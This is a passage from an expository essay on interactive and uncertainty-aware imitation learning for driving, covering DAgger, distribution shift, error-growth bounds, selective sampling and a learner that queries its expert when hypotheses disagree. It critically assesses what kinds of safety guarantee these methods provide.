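# Uncertainty-aware interactive imitation learning and the limits of its safety guarantees

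## Imitation learning, questions to an expert, and what "safe" can mean

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by copying someone who can already do it. Engineers use it where showing the right behaviour is easier than writing rules for it, and driving has been a standard example for more than thirty years. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a neural network that steered a car on public roads. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA returned to the idea with a far larger network and about 72 hours of recorded human driving.

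The expert is the person or program that supplies the behaviour, and the learner is the system being trained. In the simplest setup, the expert demonstrates the task and then leaves. In interactive imitation learning, the expert stays available to answer queries, which are requests from the learner to choose the action in the present situation. An uncertainty-aware learner also estimates how well it knows what the expert would do, so that it can ask when it doesn't know and otherwise act alone. Much of the appeal of this approach is safety, but researchers use that word for several quite different things, and whether the approach is safe depends on which one is meant.

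### A small error at a junction

When a car approaches a left turn, its state is everything relevant to the next decision, including its position, heading, speed and the traffic nearby. In practice, a camera image often stands in for all of these. An action in this example is a steering command. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, records the states an expert driver encountered and the actions the driver took, then fits a policy to these pairs by ordinary supervised learning.

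The problem is which states the learner is fitted on. Let E be the expert's policy and L the learner's, d(E) and d(L) the distributions of states that each reaches when it drives, and ℓ(s, L) the learner's error in state s (say, 1 if its action differs from the expert's and 0 if not). Behaviour cloning looks for the L that makes the average of ℓ(s, L) small over d(E), but performance on the road depends on the average over d(L). Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set the problem up this way and point out that nobody can compute d(L) in advance, so one has to let the learner drive and see where it goes. A low error on expert data is therefore necessary for good driving but not sufficient. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) builds its whole experiment on this point.

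In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how wide the gap can be, using 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct scenes from real driving logs. Four leading driving models produced successful plans for 86 to 95 per cent of turns when the test placed them in states a human driver had reached. When the same models had to drive the turns themselves, they passed only 9 to 68 per cent, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. Inside junctions, one model's plans strayed outside a one-metre corridor around the human path on 2 to 3 per cent of frames when it started from the human's positions, and on 12 per cent when it continued from its own positions.

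Small errors caused the failures. Gao and colleagues took turns that three models had passed and rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entry to the junction. Each model then failed roughly a fifth to a third of the turns when the rotation was toward its weaker side, while a sideways shift of 5 centimetres had almost no effect. A plausible explanation is that human drivers seldom enter a junction 4 degrees off line, so the logs contain few examples of the correction. The learner would then steer back too little, and the heading error would grow, taking the car further from any state in the human driving data. Gao and colleagues trace the failure to this weak correction but leave open what in the models causes it. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a cloned policy that starts at the edge of a road drifts off, while a policy that learned from its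 own simulated driving slows down and turns back into the lane.

Bojarski and colleagues had met the problem ten years earlier. They wrote that human driving data was not enough, because a network that never learns to recover from mistakes lets the car drift off the road. So they artificially shifted and rotated the camera images and labelled each one with the steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds. Their test car then steered itself for about 98 per cent of a typical drive in New Jersey, although that figure excludes lane changes and turns from one road to another.

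A modern version of the remedy has done less well on turns. Gao and colleagues trained a policy on data from cars they had pushed off course at junctions. It coped with 23 of 27 such pushes, against 14 for a control policy trained for just as long without the new data. When driving by itself, however, it passed no more turns than the control, and it passed fewer on one of the three simulators. Learning to correct for a push seems to differ from learning to correct one's own mistakes.

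### The DAgger loop

Ross and colleagues had proposed letting the learner make those mistakes while an expert supplied the right answers. Their method, Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), runs in rounds.

1. The expert performs the task. The recorded states and actions form the first dataset, and a first policy learns from it.
2. The learner performs the task with its current policy, mistakes included, and the system records every state it reaches.
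3. The expert labels each of those states with the action he or she would have taken there.
4. The new pairs join the old ones, and nothing drops out of the dataset.
5. A new policy learns from the whole dataset, and the loop returns to step 2. After a set number of rounds the engineer keeps the policy that did best on validation data.

In step 2, the expert may also take control at random times, for a smaller share of the time each round. This keeps the poor early policies from filling the dataset with states that no later policy will visit.

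Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, with a human expert at the joystick. The cloned policy kept falling off no matter how many expert laps it was trained on, because the laps were very similar and showed no recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap of new labels per round, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds. In a platform game, the cloned policy got stuck in front of obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from a good distance, so no demonstration showed what to do right next to an obstacle.

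The method still works on current models. Gao and colleagues took a lane-keeping model not designed for turns at junctions and retrained 5 per cent of its parameters. Training on logged human driving raised its pass rate on turns in one simulator from 19 to 51 per cent, and a DAgger stage then raised it to 76 per cent. That stage also added a rule-based speed controller, but removing the controller left the pass rate on turns about the same, while removing the labels on the learner's own states lowered it by 9 to 15 points, depending on the simulator. A program, not a human expert, supplied these labels by computing a path from each state back to the human driver's trajectory.

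When no log supplies the answer, a person must provide it, and *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) identifies this manual labelling as the limit on DAgger's scale. One way to reduce this labelling is to let the expert decide when to intervene, an arrangement called human-gated. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses 11,162 stretches of driving from Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai in which a driver or safety tester took over from the system, and describes these data as imperfect in its subtitle. Human gating requires a person to watch all the time and notice trouble early enough. In a robot-gated scheme, the learner decides when to ask the expert, using a test called the query rule. The expert can then attend to something else, but the scheme depends on the learner's estimate of its own uncertainty.

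### What can shift, and what a learner can be unsure of

Distribution shift is a difference between what the learner meets in training and what it meets in use. The heading error at the junction is a shift that the learner itself causes, and DAgger addresses it. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) argue that the learner's errors don't fully explain distribution shift. Outside disturbances, a faulty model of the vehicle and uncertainty about its starting state also move the system into new states, even if the learner copies its expert perfectly. For example, a learner that perfectly copies how an expert drives in summer will still slide on ice. More rounds of DAgger help only if the expert labels states from the changed conditions, and Gahlawat and colleagues add that for safety-critical systems, access to an interactive expert or a simulator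 is often too expensive or impossible.

The expert's behaviour can also change. In one experiment in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), a robot learns to wipe a whiteboard from a person who first wipes in a straight line and later in a zig-zag. Two existing query rules, EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger, did not detect that the robot needed new instruction, because their uncertainty estimates were not tied to the expert's current behaviour. The paper's own rule, ConformalDAgger, did lead the robot to ask. DAgger keeps every old label, which is normally useful, but after a shift like this the dataset contains conflicting straight and zig-zag labels for nearly the same view of the board.

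Uncertainty about the expert's next action also has more than one source, and only some of it is a reason to ask. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability in what is being predicted, and no amount of data removes it. Suppose a driver in an empty car park sometimes passes a pillar on the left and sometimes on the right. More recordings will not settle which side comes next, whereas a few labels might help a great deal at the first snow-covered junction. A query rule that responds to any spread in the predictions will keep asking the expert about the pillar indefinitely. The whiteboard robot shows a milder form of this problem. Even while the person wiped steadily, noise in the human's remote-controlled corrections left the robot somewhat uncertain, though never enough to trigger a question.

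The opposite mistake, where the learner is confident but wrong, is more dangerous because a query rule that relies on the learner's confidence won't call the expert when the expert should step in.

### Diaz Cabrera's claim

In *Interactive and Uncertainty-aware Imitation Learning*, a master's thesis from Concordia University in Montréal, Diaz Cabrera (2018) calls these algorithms "a fundamental step towards the derivation of policies that can guarantee safety". He means safety in deployment as well as in training.

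Diaz Cabrera's argument starts from a weakness in DAgger. The loop lets a partly trained policy drive at times chosen at random or by a fixed schedule, and its analysis assumes that the expert can correct the resulting mistakes. In a racing game, the program puts the kart back on the track, but a real car may reach a state from which nobody can recover it. He therefore wants to use uncertainty estimates to decide whether the policy or the expert drives, and he defines what this should achieve.

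He divides the states into three regions. The optimality region contains the states that the expert's own behaviour visits. The recoverability region contains the states from which the expert, after taking control, returns to the optimality region in a finite number of steps. All remaining states form the uncertainty region, where recovery is impossible or inadvisable. At the junction, a car on the human line is in the optimality region, a car 4 degrees off is probably only in the recoverability region, and a car overturned in the ditch is in the uncertainty region.

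The last name is misleading because it suggests states the learner does not know, whereas the definition covers states from which the expert cannot recover. A snow-covered junction may be new to the learner but easy for the expert. An ordinary bend may look familiar to the learner even when the car is going too fast for anyone to help. An estimate of the learner's uncertainty responds to unfamiliarity, so it picks out the dangerous states only to the extent that they are also the unfamiliar ones. That overlap has to be tested empirically because it does not follow from the definitions.

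On this basis, Diaz Cabrera calls a training process safe if it guarantees recoverability and exhaustiveness. Recoverability requires every run to start and end in the optimality region and include at least one state in the recoverability region. Exhaustiveness requires the policy to give at least one action a positive probability in every state.

But every policy is exhaustive under this definition, because a policy's action probabilities in any given state add up to one, so at least one of them is above zero. Even a policy that swerves a car into oncoming traffic in every unfamiliar state qualifies. Diaz Cabrera evidently wanted more than this, since he goes on to speak of finding a suitable action for situations outside the training data, but his definition omits the word "suitable". With that word added, the condition would require acceptable behaviour in every possible state, which is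 what a safe learner was supposed to provide, and the definition offers no method for achieving it.

Recoverability is a more substantive requirement, because a run that ends in the ditch violates it. But it doesn't limit how long a recovery may take or how much harm it may cause, and it constrains the start and end of a run more than the middle, so a car that mounts the pavement and drops back into its lane satisfies it. Diaz Cabrera tested his algorithm on simulated lane following, claims "expert-bounded" safety for the training phase, and leaves the behaviour of the finished policy to future work. His work therefore does not establish his claim about safety in deployment, which needs support from elsewhere.

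### Four meanings of "guarantee"

"Guarantee" can refer to at least four different statements, and evidence for one may provide little support for another.

The most familiar meaning of "safe" in the theory is low average error, which means that the learner's expected total cost over a run exceeds the expert's by no more than a stated amount. Ross and colleagues prove a bound of this form for DAgger. A car that makes five decisions a second and departs from its expert in one of every thousand does so about 18 times an hour. This average rate is the same whether all 18 departures are harmless or one of them causes a collision.

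A passenger would rather know the probability that anything harmful happens between departure and arrival. Under a guarantee of low harm over the whole run, the probability that no harmful event occurs is at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. A low probability of harm at each step does not ensure this. If each step carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful event in 10,000 steps is about 63 per cent, and at five decisions a second, 10,000 steps take just over half an hour. Someone must also specify beforehand which events count as harmful, and one of the attractions of imitation learning was that it spared engineers that sort of specification.

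A coverage guarantee applies to the learner's predictions. The learner predicts a set of candidate actions instead of a single one, and the set is guaranteed to contain the expert's action in, say, 95 per cent of cases. If the set has one member, the learner can take that action, and if it has several, the learner can ask the expert. The guarantee does not cover the consequences of the learner's actions, and the misses may cluster at junctions. A set that lists every possible action has perfect coverage, but it gives the learner no basis for choosing an action without asking.

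The strictest safety guarantee is a proof that the system never enters certain states. Engineers seek such a proof through reachability analysis. They use a model of the vehicle's motion to calculate which states it could reach, then restrict its controls so that it cannot reach the forbidden ones. Diaz Cabrera notes that this calculation becomes impractical when the state has very many dimensions, as a camera image does. The proof also holds only if the vehicle behaves as the model assumes. Gahlawat and colleagues seek a somewhat weaker guarantee, a bound on how far the distribution of the real system's states can be from the expert's, given a partly known model and assumptions about the rest.

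In imitation learning, each of these guarantees is relative to the expert. Average error is the difference between the learner's cost and the expert's. If a learner behaves differently from its expert in at most a fraction δ of runs, its probability of harm is at most the expert's plus δ. Coverage treats the expert's action as correct by definition. A certificate that keeps the system close to the expert's trajectories also keeps it close to any that are dangerous. An engineer may forbid a state that the expert would have entered, but the added safety comes from the prohibition and whatever enforces it. Diaz Cabrera mentions that a learner that explores for itself might outperform a poor demonstrator. The learner could hardly tell that it had done so without a measure of cost other than the expert's example.

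So none of the four, to the extent that it comes from copying, makes the learner safer than the person it copies. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) makes a similar point about performance, that even perfect imitation of imperfect demonstrations can lead to poor results. For example, on one of the simulators that Gao and colleagues used, the recorded human drive leaves the mapped road area on 12 of 113 turns, by less than 0.8 metres each time. A learner that reproduced that drive without error would leave the area on the same 12 turns.

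## Theorems on how imitation errors grow and what expert labels buy

Low average error has the longest history of the four guarantees. The theory bounds how much worse than the expert a policy with a given error rate can do over a whole run. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that for behaviour cloning this gap can grow with the square of the length of the task. Later researchers have studied whether querying the expert slows that growth, and under which assumptions.

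### Why the gap can grow with the square of the time

Suppose a run lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. J(E) is the expert's expected total cost, and J(L) is the learner's. The learner has cloned the expert but would choose a different action in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. For simplicity, assume the expert always takes the same action in the same state.

1. Until the learner first departs from the expert, both pass through the same states. The chance of a departure somewhere in the learner's run therefore equals the chance that the learner would have chosen differently somewhere along an expert's run.
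2. That chance is at most Tε, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.
3. After the departure, the learner may be in states that no demonstration covered, and it may pay the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. At most T steps remain.

Multiplying the chance by the damage gives J(L) ≤ J(E) + T²ε.

Ross and colleagues point out that the bound is tight, meaning that the cost does grow this way on some problems. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. During training it is given the correct previous item, but in use it relies on its own prediction, so one mistake can make every later prediction wrong until another mistake happens to reverse the error. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.001, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 284 wrong predictions,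 compared with one if errors did not spread. Here T²ε is 1,000, which is the most any run can cost, so the bound is uninformative.

### What recoverability changes

Ross and colleagues get a better bound by measuring the error rate ε on the states the learner itself reaches and assuming a limit, u, on the damage from a single wrong action. This limit is the most that total cost can rise if the learner takes one wrong action and the expert finishes the run. In the theory, recoverability usually means this number, whereas Diaz Cabrera uses a region of recoverable states.

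The proof uses a series of hypothetical runs in which the learner controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. The expert controls the whole run at t = 0, and the learner does at t = T. Raising t by one changes a single decision, made in a state the learner reached by itself. That change adds nothing to the total cost if the learner agrees with the expert, and at most u if it doesn't. Adding up all T changes gives J(L) ≤ J(E) + uTε.

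On a wide, empty road, correcting a mistake may take only a second or two of steering, so u is small. On a mountain road without a barrier, one wrong turn can ruin the rest of the run, which puts u close to T and returns the bound to T²ε. Linear growth therefore depends partly on whether the task allows recovery from mistakes, and no amount of labelling can produce it in a task that doesn't.

### The reduction to no-regret learning

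The improved bound needs a learner that makes few errors on the states it visits, which behaviour cloning fails to provide. Ross and colleagues obtain one by treating DAgger as online learning, which proceeds in rounds. In round i, the algorithm commits to a policy L(i) and then learns how every policy would have done on that round's data. In DAgger, the data are the states that L(i) visited, with the expert's labels. Regret in this setting is the average loss of the policies used, minus the average loss of the best single policy chosen afterwards with all the data in hand. An algorithm is no-regret if this difference shrinks to zero as the rounds go on. Retraining on all the data collected so far, as DAgger does, is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point.

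The loss of L(i) in round i is its error rate on its own states. Let ε* be the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight, and γ the regret. The policies played then have an average error of at most ε* + γ, so at least one of them has an error no higher than that. Substituting that policy's error into the bound above gives J(L) ≤ J(E) + uTε* plus a constant. This takes on the order of uT rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors.

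The guarantee is useful only if ε* and γ are small. If no policy available to the learner can match the expert on all the states it visits, ε* stays large however long the expert keeps labelling. The standard bounds on γ assume a convex loss, and a deep network's loss is not convex in its weights. The theorem also assumes that each round starts afresh, but a car in traffic cannot be reset. Finally, the result above assumes unlimited data in every round. With a few runs per round, the proven requirement rises to the order of u²T² rounds, or about a million for T = 1,000 and u = 1, although Ross and colleagues expected a sharper analysis to reduce it to the order of T. Their racing kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds, so the theorem does not explain why DAgger worked so quickly there.

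### A thousand steps without a mistake

A drive of three minutes and twenty seconds at five decisions a second has T = 1,000. If the error rate is 0.001 and the cost counts departures from the expert, so that u = 1, the quadratic bound is 1,000 and the linear bound is 1. The linear bound still allows an average of one mistake per run. At that rate, if mistakes were independent, only 37 per cent of runs would contain none.

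For a 99 per cent chance of a run without mistakes, the error rate must be about 0.00001, a hundred times lower. Summing the error chances over all steps gives the same figure without assuming that errors are independent, since the total, Tε, must not exceed 0.01. By the same standard, an hour's drive of 18,000 steps needs an error rate of about one in 1.8 million. Such low rates are also hard to check, because a tester would need about 300,000 independently sampled states without a single error to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.00001.

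The theorem also doesn't distinguish between a learner that loses one point in every run and one that copies the expert perfectly except in one run in 1,000, when it crashes at the start and loses all 1,000 points. Because no step can lose more than one point, a fatal crash never counts for more than a run full of trivial errors. A bound on average loss therefore doesn't guarantee safety when a single mistake can't be undone.

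### Selective sampling

In DAgger, the expert labels every state the learner visits. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, let the learner choose which labels to request and prove limits on both its mistakes and its queries. In each round of the basic setting, the learner sees a situation, picks an action and decides whether to ask for the expert's choice. The noisy expert answers with a random draw from probabilities that depend on the situation. The learner aims to match the expert's most probable action.

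The margin of a situation is the probability of the expert's most likely action minus that of the runner-up. A driver who would turn left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2 has a margin of 0.6. With two actions, a score between −1 (always right) and +1 (always left) fully describes the expert's behavior in a situation. Its sign gives the preferred action, and its absolute value is the margin. The learner estimates this score and calculates a width, Δ, which is the furthest any function in its class can lie from the estimate in the present situation while staying close to the learner's earlier estimates in the situations where it asked the expert.

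The learner queries the expert when the absolute value of its estimate is at most Δ. Suppose the estimate is 0.6. If Δ is 0.3, the true score lies between 0.3 and 0.9, so the expert prefers left and the learner doesn't need to query. If Δ is 0.7, the true score could be as low as −0.1, so the learner queries. Similarly, with more than two actions, the learner queries unless the estimated margin exceeds 2γΔ, where γ is a constant that depends on how scores translate into probabilities.

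With probability at least 1 − δ, the true score stays within Δ of the estimate in every round, so the learner takes the expert's preferred action whenever it does not query the expert. This matters more for safety than a low average error, because it rules out the confident mistakes that make a query rule dangerous. But the guarantee depends on realizability, the assumption that the expert's true score function is in the learner's function class. If it isn't, all the functions that fit the past data may give the same wrong answer, and Δ will be small where it should be large. When the guarantee holds, the learner makes mistakes only in rounds where it queries the expert. In the algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues, the learner acts before the label arrives, so the label improves only later decisions.

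How many mistakes and queries there are depends on how often the expert is nearly undecided. Choose a threshold g and let m(g) be the number of rounds with a margin of g or less. Regret here is the number of times the learner's action fails to match the expert's noisy label, minus the number of times the expert's preferred action would have failed to match it. For a finite class F, and leaving out constants and logarithms of the number of rounds,

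- regret is at most g·m(g) + log|F|/g,
- queries are at most m(g) + D·log|F|/g².

D is the eluder dimension of the class, which is roughly how many situations in a row a learner can get wrong even though it remembers all the earlier ones. Both bounds hold for every g, so one can use the value that makes them smallest.

If the margin is always above 0.2 and the class contains a million functions, the regret is on the order of 69 and the number of queries on the order of 345 times D, however many rounds the learner runs. For the driver who passes the pillar on either side, the margin is zero, so m(g) and the bound on queries rise with every pass, but the regret stays small because neither side is wrong. Sekhari and colleagues also describe a class in which any learner that makes fewer than √m queries in m rounds suffers a regret of at least √m on some problem.

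The method extends to imitation over many steps, where the learner's actions determine what it sees next. The bounds in this setting count small margins only along the noiseless expert's path, so they don't get worse if the expert would be undecided in unusual states that only the learner reaches. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, the algorithm performed as well as methods that always query the expert, with significantly fewer queries.

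### Cloning without the penalty for length

Until 2024, the theory seemed to clearly favour interaction. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) recounts that cloning needed, in the worst case, a number of expert runs proportional to T² to reduce the gap to a given size, while interactive methods could do so with a number proportional to T. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of this difference came from how theorists had trained and analysed the clone.

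Foster and colleagues use the logarithmic loss, already common in practice, which penalises a policy more when it gives the expert's action less probability. They assume a deterministic expert, a finite class of P policies that includes the expert's, and a total reward per run between 0 and R. After n expert runs, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most 8R·log(2P/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps, T, does not appear in this bound. They directly bound the chance that the learner departs from the expert at any point in a run, whereas the older argument multiplies a per-step error rate by T. That chance is the same on the expert's runs as on the learner's, so expert data are enough to bound it.

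This intermediate step comes closer to a safety guarantee than the final bound, because it limits the chance that the learner departs from its expert at all. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, about 13,500 expert runs bring that chance below 1 per cent. Real policy classes are far larger. If every setting of a network with a million 32-bit weights counts as a separate policy, the formula gives nearly 18 billion runs. Finer measures of the network's complexity would lower that number, but someone would have to calculate them for that particular network.

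Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can do better in general. For any learner, they construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which the gap is at least of the order of T/n, even though mistakes there are easy to recover from. Interaction can still help if the learner trains a separate policy for each time step, but nearly all practical systems use one network throughout. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between the cloned policy and the expert did not grow with the length of the task. In keeping with these results, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) advises engineers to look for the causes of failure in data coverage, training choices and distribution shift rather than in supervised learning itself.

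### Continuous actions

A steering angle can take any value in a range, and the proof by Foster and colleagues counts any difference from the expert's angle as a departure. A clone that steers 10.001 degrees where the expert steers 10 has departed, and it will do so at almost every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) therefore measures how far the learner strays. It proves that on some problems the error in use exceeds the error on expert data by a factor that grows exponentially with T, which is much worse than quadratic growth. For example, a deviation of one millimetre that grows by 5 per cent per step reaches 17 metres after 200 steps.

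This happens even in stable systems, where the effect of a disturbance dies out if the controller does not react to it. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system is the real one. Doing nothing would keep either system stable but would imitate the expert poorly. Any smooth policy that imitates well will destabilise one of the two. In a simulation of such a system, applying random inputs or none at all eventually led to smaller errors than any learned policy did.

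The theorem assumes that the learner doesn't know the dynamics, cannot interact with the expert or the environment, and returns a smooth policy whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. Dropping these restrictions can help. Policies that commit to several actions at a time did better in the simulation, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both this approach and deliberately exploratory demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning also works if the expert data are spread widely enough. If the system is unstable, however, no method that relies on demonstrations alone avoids the exponential growth. Rounding the controls to a finite grid makes the actions discrete again, but *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) derives a lower bound in which the rounding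 error, multiplied by T, remains however much data the learner has.

None of this contradicts Foster and colleagues, whose proof requires a closeness to the expert that a learner cannot reach when actions are deterministic and continuous. Their walking robot had continuous controls and showed no error growth, which is possible because the exponential result concerns the worst problems in a family. Whether a given vehicle resembles those problems has to be measured.

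### Experts who slip and learners that are too small

Foster and colleagues suspected that the practical benefits of interaction came from features their assumptions leave out. Two papers from 2026 identify such features. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the expert take a random action with a small probability at each step, and compare the learner with a flawless version of that expert. If the expert slips in 1 per cent of steps, only about one in 23,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps contains no slips. They prove that the number of demonstrations needed for cloning grows exponentially with T once the slip rate exceeds roughly 1/T, as Sekhari and colleagues had found for their own noisy expert. If the learner instead queries the expert about states from its own runs, the number of rounds needed grows only as T², because a slip in one label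 does not affect the rest of the run. The proof assumes that the learner knows how often and how the expert slips, though a version for deterministic experts does not need that knowledge.

The other feature is a learner that cannot represent its expert's policy, a condition called misspecification. A small network may be unable to reproduce a large one, and a camera may miss what a driver sees. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) describes the resulting error as irreducible. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), Viano, Moulin and colleagues avoid part of the problem. Their learner needs to represent only the expert's value function, which is the total reward to expect after each action if the expert then takes over. This can be much simpler than the policy, since an expert may choose among equally good actions for reasons that don't affect the result. They prove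 that their interactive algorithm, OVI, succeeds under this condition and that learning from demonstrations alone in general cannot. In simulated control tasks, OVI outperformed both cloning and DAgger, most of all when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. The number of queries required by the guarantee is far from practical, since it grows with the fifth power of T, which is ten billion for T = 100 even before other factors are included.

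### What a label costs

Even with a flawless expert and a learner that can represent the expert's policy, the comparison depends on how labelling effort is measured. Foster and colleagues count whole labelled runs. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states, because labelling one state is less work than labelling 1,000. In their algorithm, STAGGER, the learner completes a run and the expert labels one state picked from it at random. After N such labels, the gap is at most on the order of uT·log P/N.

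Suppose one expert answer costs C times as much as one demonstrated action. For the same budget, STAGGER has a better guarantee than cloning if C is well below R/u. With R = 1,000, u = 1 and C = 3, its bound is about 330 times smaller. The measured advantage was more modest, with STAGGER equalling or beating cloning with half as many labels on several of four simulated robots. These robots have continuous controls, whereas the theorem requires discrete actions. It also requires a deterministic expert within the learner's class. The bound for cloning has the same requirements, so the two results are compatible. But if one mistake can forfeit the whole reward, u equals R, and STAGGER has the better guarantee only if C is well below 1. Li and Zhang assume that C is at least 1, so their theorem shows no advantage in that case.

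They also construct a problem in which querying the expert from the start is a poor way to learn. The expert walks along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong step is fatal, and occasionally moves onto a safe slope. A wrong step on the slope leads to a rest area, which the learner can leave only if it knows the way out. The expert never enters the rest area, so a policy cloned from its demonstrations doesn't learn the way out and gets stuck there. STAGGER's early policies keep falling off the cliff and therefore see little of the edge, and even a number of queries proportional to T times the number of states does not bring its performance close to the expert's. A hybrid that first learns the edge from demonstrations and then makes a few queries matches the expert exactly. Because the demonstrations have taught it every step along the cliff, it can survive long enough to reach the rest area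 and ask the expert for the way out.

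## Theorems for a learner that asks when its hypotheses disagree

Ross and colleagues prove their bound for runs that each start afresh, and most of the theorems above also assume a limit on how badly a run can go, although nobody can say in advance how bad a car's worst accident could be. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) makes neither assumption. Its learner has a single run that never resets, with no guarantee that its mistakes can be corrected. The paper's example is a sales representative who emails potential clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation could anticipate everything that clients will want.

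The learner must start with a list of hypotheses about its expert, one of which is exactly right, and the expert must be available at every step. The learner queries the expert when the plausible hypotheses disagree. The aim is to keep harm low over the whole run, so an event that would have been very unlikely with the expert in charge should remain unlikely with the learner in charge.

### From disagreement to a query

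Each hypothesis is a complete policy, and its probabilities may depend on the whole history so far.

1. The learner gives each hypothesis a positive prior weight, and the weights add up to 1.
2. Whenever the expert acts, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the expert's action, then rescales the weights so that they again add up to 1. The result is the posterior. The learner's own actions leave it unchanged, since they carry no evidence about the expert.
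3. The learner ranks the hypotheses by weight and forms a top set. A hypothesis belongs to it if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The designer chooses α, between 0 and 1, and a smaller α admits more hypotheses.
4. For each action, the learner finds the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives to it. The learner takes the action by itself with that probability.
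5. These minimums add up to 1 or less. With the leftover probability, θ, the learner queries, and the expert acts in its place for that step.

Suppose that a car reaches a junction with two models of the expert in its top set.

| | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second model | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Learner acts alone | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The minimums add up to 0.7, so the learner queries with probability 0.3. It queries because the models disagree, not because they are random. If both models gave an even chance to each side of the pillar in the car park, the minimums would add up to 1 and the learner would never query. If one model were certain of left and the other of right, both minimums would be 0 and the learner would always query.

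If the two models start with equal weight, each left turn by the expert cuts the second model's weight by a third relative to the first's. With α = 0.1, six left turns in a row remove the second model from the top set. With α = 0.0001, it takes 23. The minimums then add up to 1, so the learner stops querying and the weights never change. If the second model was the true one, the learner will copy the wrong model forever. An expert who follows the second model begins with six left turns about 5 per cent of the time, but with 23 only about 8 times in a million, so a smaller α is safer.

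### Three theorems

Let w be the prior weight of the expert's true policy, K the number of actions and θ(t) the query probability at step t. Theorem 2 in the paper covers the failure just described. The true policy stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.

The proof uses the fact that one divided by the true policy's weight does not rise on average, however the data turn out. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the next step with a share price. If a price does not rise on average, the chance that it ever multiplies by 100 is at most 1 in 100, because otherwise an investor could expect to profit by buying now and selling only then. So the chance that the true policy's weight ever falls from w to α is at most α/w. A policy whose weight stays above α always passes the test in step 3, because the combined weight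 there cannot exceed 1.

While the true policy is in the top set, the learner is never more likely to take an action by itself than the expert is to take it, so it gives zero probability to actions the expert would never take. The chance that it ever takes such an action is therefore at most α/w, however long it runs.

A learner that always queries would satisfy this too, so Theorem 1 limits the queries. The expected value of the sum of θ(t)³ over all steps is at most

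s = K·(24/w + 12)/α³.

Since the sum is finite over an endless run, the query probability has to shrink, but the queries need not stop. If θ(t) fell as 1/√t, the cubes would add up to less than 3, yet the learner would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and 20,000 times in the first hundred million. The cube appears because the proof bounds squared disagreement on the expert's observed actions, and the learner observes an action only with probability θ, which adds another factor of θ.

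Theorem 5 concerns events that the expert might cause, but rarely. Let p be the probability of some event within the first t steps if the expert acted throughout. Then the probability that the event happens under the learner, with the true policy in the top set all along, is at most

t²s / [log(t²s/27p) − 3·log log(1 + (t²s)^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3)))]³.

As p approaches zero, so does the bound, but only about as fast as one over the cube of log(1/p).

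Such an event can become more likely under the learner because the probabilities of the learner's own actions and the expert's answers add up. If the first model in the table is the true one, the expert turns right with probability 0.1. The learner turns right by itself with probability 0.1, and the expert turns right after a query with probability 0.3 × 0.1, for a total of 0.13. In general, an action's probability grows by a factor of at most 1 + θ at each step, and these factors multiply over a run. Theorem 1 controls the querying only on average, so a rare event might coincide with an unusually long stretch of queries. Allowing for that possibility weakens the result to a logarithm.

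Theorem 5 has an advantage over a bound on average loss because it doesn't assume a limit on how bad the event may be. Cohen and colleagues argue that a rise from one in a billion to 1 per cent should worry people far more than a rise from 1 to 2 per cent, because when people keep an event that rare, they usually have a good reason. An average of bounded losses treats the two rises as nearly the same.

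### Putting numbers in

The drive in the previous section lasted three minutes and twenty seconds, or 1,000 steps. For that drive, with two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, Theorem 2 guarantees that the true policy stays in the top set with a probability of at least 99 per cent. The other two theorems are uninformative at this scale.

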